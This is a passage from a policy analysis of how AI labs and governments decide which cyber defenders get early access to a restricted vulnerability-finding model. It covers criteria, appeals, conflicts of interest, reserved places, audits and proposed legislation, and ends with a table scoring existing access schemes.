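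The developer then rates each defender on maturity, meaning good security and the staff to use the tool, and on criticality, meaning the damage that would follow if the organisation failed. Organisations that score high on both, such as the makers of major operating systems, come first. Critical organisations with low maturity, such as many power and water companies, also have priority but need support. Skilled researchers whose own systems matter little come next, and they would be among the first to lose access if a model suddenly became much more dangerous.

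The framework's priority for weak but critical defenders conflicts with its entry conditions. Under the framework, every user of an advanced model should have moderately mature security, a way to oversee how staff use the model and a record of resolving incidents. Stronger models require more mature defenders. A rural hospital with two IT employees would not meet these conditions, although an attack on it could kill people. Giving mature defenders access first also tends to reward past spending on security, so it can favor rich customers even if no one considers revenue.

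The framework proposes reaching such places through their suppliers and security contractors, or running the model on their behalf, which is sensible as long as somebody serves them. Some weak defenders may also need more basic help. The framework reviews five well-known attacks on infrastructure, and three of them involved no major software flaw. In the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, the main weakness was a remote login without a second proof of identity, which an engineer with a checklist could have fixed without Mythos.

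*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes the simpler principle that access should narrow as a model's capability and potential for harm increase. It also warns against using fear of the strongest models to justify restricting weak ones. But because the principle considers only the model, it doesn't settle whether the pump company or the utility should get access.

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and agencies while open models catch up anyway, and that the effort should go into patching and stronger systems instead. The backlog of unrepaired flaws supports the second point. However, the Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, and a lab can pay for repairs while it restricts a model. The objection is therefore strongest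 against open-ended restrictions.

### Criteria, reasons and appeals

A framework gives a lab a goal, but the lab can still favour a customer and justify the choice by citing the customer's maturity. Procedural rules can make that harder.

The most basic rule is that a lab publishes its thresholds and the evidence it accepts before taking applications. Applicants could then see which requirements they don't meet, and refused firms could compare their cases. Well before Mythos, *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) recommended that labs publish such criteria, including those for widening and withdrawing access.

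Impostors can also read published criteria. Anthropic's conditions for small testing firms include a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers, which a patient criminal group could arrange. A lab can limit this danger by publishing its standards but keeping its fraud checks secret. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information about how a lab governs itself, which the lab can release, from information about what its models can do.

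With written reasons, a refused applicant would know which condition it failed. Someone who took no part in the first decision would review any appeal. Suppose a lab has refused 900 honest applicants and 100 malicious ones, and the second reviewer reverses 60 percent of the honest refusals and 2 percent of the malicious ones. The appeals would admit 540 honest applicants and 2 malicious ones. That is probably a good trade for a tier whose safeguards still block most attacks, but a bad one for a tier that permits attacks on power grids.

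Some refusals are based on intelligence that the lab cannot reveal, so a written reason would be either useless or harmful. A reviewer with a security clearance could check the evidence and tell the applicant only whether the refusal stands.

Congress is considering something similar for orders that suspend whole models. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require the Commerce Department to state the basis for an emergency order and the conditions for lifting it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The developer could demand a fast hearing where the government would have to justify the order. Anthropic had none of these protections on 12 June. But the bill protects developers, so a hospital that lost access to the model would not get a hearing.

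### Money and sales staff

A lab could publish which early users invest in it, supply it or buy from it above a certain amount. If it keeps the names secret for security, it could publish totals, such as how many early users hold its shares. Outsiders could then see whether investors and large customers make up an unusually large part of the list.

Such a disclosure could mislead because nearly every company that makes important software is a customer or supplier of some AI lab, as several of Glasswing's launch partners are. The totals would be more informative if the lab also published the share of applicants with the same ties whom it refused. Officials who help select trusted partners should disclose their own ties, because their investments and donors raise the same question.

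One rule would separate sales from vetting when a lab decides on applications. The reviewers would not see the size of a contract or report to the head of sales, and the lab would record every attempt by sales staff to influence them. In the earlier formula $S + wR$, where $S$ is an applicant's security value and $R$ its revenue, this rule aims to reduce the weight $w$ to zero. The need for it is clearest in Google's programme, because applications start with the Google Cloud account team.

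Sales staff have useful knowledge about applicants. An account manager who has worked with a hospital for five years knows that it is a real hospital and how well it runs its systems. The lab could let account managers add facts to an applicant's file but not make recommendations. This rule can't stop a chief executive from calling the reviewers about an important investor, so an auditor would need to check for that kind of pressure.

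### Reserved places and free use

A lab could reserve a fixed share of its early-access places, perhaps a fifth, for hospitals, small utilities and volunteer software maintainers, and let them use the model for free. This rule would best satisfy people who think the weakest should come first. It would also stop a busy lab from always choosing the applicants who are easiest to serve.

Free use alone is not worth much to organisations that lack the staff to act on the findings, because those staff cost far more than the model. A poorly protected account is also easier to steal. Reserved places therefore make sense mostly for organisations with a contractor or supplier who can use the model, and the rest of the money should go on staff.

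The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, includes a version of this rule. Section 311 covers support for the maintainers of critical open-source software, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the bill would require AI firms to give them access to models that find and fix flaws, and would fund grants for patching. This is the clearest access right for defenders in any of the bills, but it covers only developers based in the United States. Stenberg, curl's maintainer, lives in Sweden. American companies depend on his code as much as on any American's, so the limit makes little sense on security grounds.

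### An end date and a duty to share

When a lab admits its first group, it could announce a date on which similar organisations may apply. The 2025 framework suggests giving major software makers a standard 90-day window to search their own code. Counted from 7 April, that window would have closed on 6 July. Anthropic opened applications on 6 October, after 182 days, so the rule would have halved the wait for vendors and banks as well qualified as the members.

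But a fixed date may arrive before a model is safe to release more widely, and in April Anthropic could not have known when its safeguards would be ready. The lab could end the first group's exclusivity on that date and still vet every newcomer. It could also tie wider access to an event, such as a freely available model matching the restricted model's capabilities.

Choosing that event is hard because different tests can give different results. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in July, it finished the 32-step simulated attack once in ten attempts, against three in ten for Mythos Preview in April. But on the 41 bugs in Chrome's V8 engine, it never got its own code running, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, while Mythos Preview had done so for 21. A trigger based on the simulated attack might already have been met, while one based on the V8 bugs would not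 have been close. A lab should name its test in advance so that it can't later pick whichever one suits it.

A duty to share would require members to report flaws in shared software to its maintainers and, after the patch, describe the type of mistake to others in their industry. In the spring, the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote to Amodei that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others", according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Anthropic then relaxed its non-disclosure terms. Permission to share is weaker than a duty because a bank has little reason to help a competitor.

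Such a duty could hurt maintainers, who already have thousands of reports they cannot check. Members should therefore have to send a tested patch with each report. Large firms can probably manage this, because Mosk found that members discovered many more flaws in their own software and fixed them no more slowly. The duty should exclude details of a firm's private code, which would help only attackers.

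### An outside audit

An audit is the only one of these rules that would check whether the others work. The auditor would read the full files, including the refusals, and compare applicants with similar security value. If the lab admitted its investors and customers more often than equally useful applicants with no ties to it, the auditor would report the difference without naming anyone.

It needs a lot of applications to work. Suppose the lab admits a share $p_1$ of applicants with commercial ties and $p_2$ of comparable applicants without them. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs about

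$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

files in each group. If the rates are 60 and 45 percent, $n$ is about 170, or 340 files in all. Glasswing had only about 200 members, so an auditor could have checked its individual decisions but not proved a pattern of this size. Today's open programmes may well have enough applicants.

The auditor's independence is the weak point. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would let labs pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. In a comment reproduced in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, objected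 that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. He also said the draft had better rules than the FRONTIER Act on auditors' access to information.

The FRONTIER Act would have the government license auditors and require yearly reports on their independence. But both bills are about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could meet all their requirements without reviewing any applications for access. A lab or legislator would have to add that task.

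### Who should apply the rules?

Labs can act fastest and know their models best, but they also profit from the decision about who gets early access, and nothing obliges the next lab to be careful. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *After Mythos* calls Anthropic's restricted launch responsible but points out that it was voluntary.

Leading AI companies have proposed an industry body modeled on FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The proposal concerns safety standards, but such a body could also vet defenders on behalf of all the labs. A hospital would then apply only once, and an impostor who was rejected could not try again at another lab. However, the largest labs might write the rules to suit themselves, and competition authorities would scrutinize rivals that jointly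 decide whom to refuse.

An independent allocator would have no products to sell, so it would not compete with applicants. The 2025 framework suggests handing vetting to a third party when an applicant competes with the lab, which would have helped a small vendor of security tools. But an allocator would hold the security details of thousands of organisations, making it a target for hackers. It would also need a way to make labs follow its decisions, and no such body exists yet.

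#### National governments

A government can compel a lab and knows more about spies than a lab does. In June, however, the US government handled defenders' access poorly. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders asked the administration in an open letter to reverse its action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The August framework's secrecy is a separate problem. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. They argued that showing it only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models, and that Congress needs to read it before writing its own rules. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition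 seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued to enforce a request for the document.

Officials could answer that a developer could train a model to score just below a published threshold. The groups conceded that some parts may have to stay secret, but asked for the standards, structure and operating details. They do not mention trusted partners in their letter, though a company that wants early access would find the rules for choosing those partners the most useful part.

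Congress has shown more interest in the government's access than in anyone else's. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would force developers to give the NSA a new frontier model at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for refusing. King & Spalding notes that the bill does not require approval for release, and doubts that it will pass this session. The FRONTIER Act does not address which defenders get a model early.

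Even mandatory tests depend on the tester having enough staff to finish them on time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory CAISI evaluations and finds that labs could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline.

Anthropic's draft bill is mainly about stopping models. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. No other agency could suspend it. Critics quoted by thezvi call this bar absurdly high and think Anthropic is protecting itself. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino says that the draft leaves out some of what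 the company wants and that the company will revise the parts that override state law. Bullock, who prefers the FRONTIER Act, admits that a weaker shutdown power makes some sense if one does not trust the president to use it fairly. As reported, the draft would help defenders by making a sudden cut-off like the one in June harder, but it would not help anyone get onto an early-access list.

#### Europe and international agreements

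The European Commission can use its powers under the AI Act to get officials access to models for evaluation, but those powers do not require a lab to give a European hospital early access. The Commission's planned blueprint will not require this either, because it is not binding.

Woodward and Rogoyski want allied governments to negotiate guarantees like those for energy supplies. A country that produces the models would publish its criteria for restricting access, consult its allies in advance, exempt their defenders and offer remedies. Such a deal would have helped ENISA in June. It would not help a hospital in a country without a powerful ally, and it would probably come too late for current models. Kembery and colleagues estimate that the later stages of international agreement would take three years or more, longer than any likely head start. In the meantime, Woodward and Rogoyski advise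 dependent countries to use at least two suppliers and keep a local copy of an open model.

Dividing the work is probably safest, because no single candidate is good at everything. Labs would admit users under published rules, and an auditor they could not freely choose would check the files. Governments would keep a narrow power to block a dangerous user or model, but would have to give reasons and hold a hearing. *Who Can Say No?* calls this kind of system "polycentric", meaning it has several partly independent centres that watch one another. It would be slower than leaving everything to Anthropic or the White House, but one body's mistake would be easier to correct.

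### How the existing schemes score

In this table, "no" means that the scheme's public rules contain nothing of the kind, and "unknown" means that outsiders cannot tell.

| Rule | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak | Google's Fairwind | US trusted-partner process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Partly; detailed for Red Team Access | Partly; four broad factors | Partly; three priority groups | No |
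| Written reasons | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Appeal | No; a new application after seven days | No; sometimes a second identity check | Unknown | No |
| Disclosure of commercial ties | Partly; the prospectus covers large investors but not their access | No | Unknown | No |
| Sales staff kept out of vetting | Unknown | Unknown; a purchase alone cannot guarantee access | Unknown; applications go through the account team | Unknown for political staff |
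| Reserved or subsidised places | Partly; free scans and credits for open-source projects | Partly; security grants, and approval for all verified US government bodies | Unknown | Partly; help for rural hospitals, community banks and others |
| End date for exclusivity | No date, but applications are open | No date, but applications are open | No date, but applications are open | No |
| Duty to share fixes | No; members may share | Unknown | Unknown | Partly; a voluntary clearinghouse |
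| Outside audit of access decisions | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The US process scores worst. Officials have better reasons for secrecy than the labs do, but those reasons justify withholding the tests and the threshold, and hardly extend to the conditions a hospital or software vendor must meet for early access.

Anthropic scores best on published criteria, largely because it wrote down what a red team must prove. All three labs could improve their scores without waiting for Congress, starting by publishing how many applicants they refuse and what share of those they admit were already large customers.
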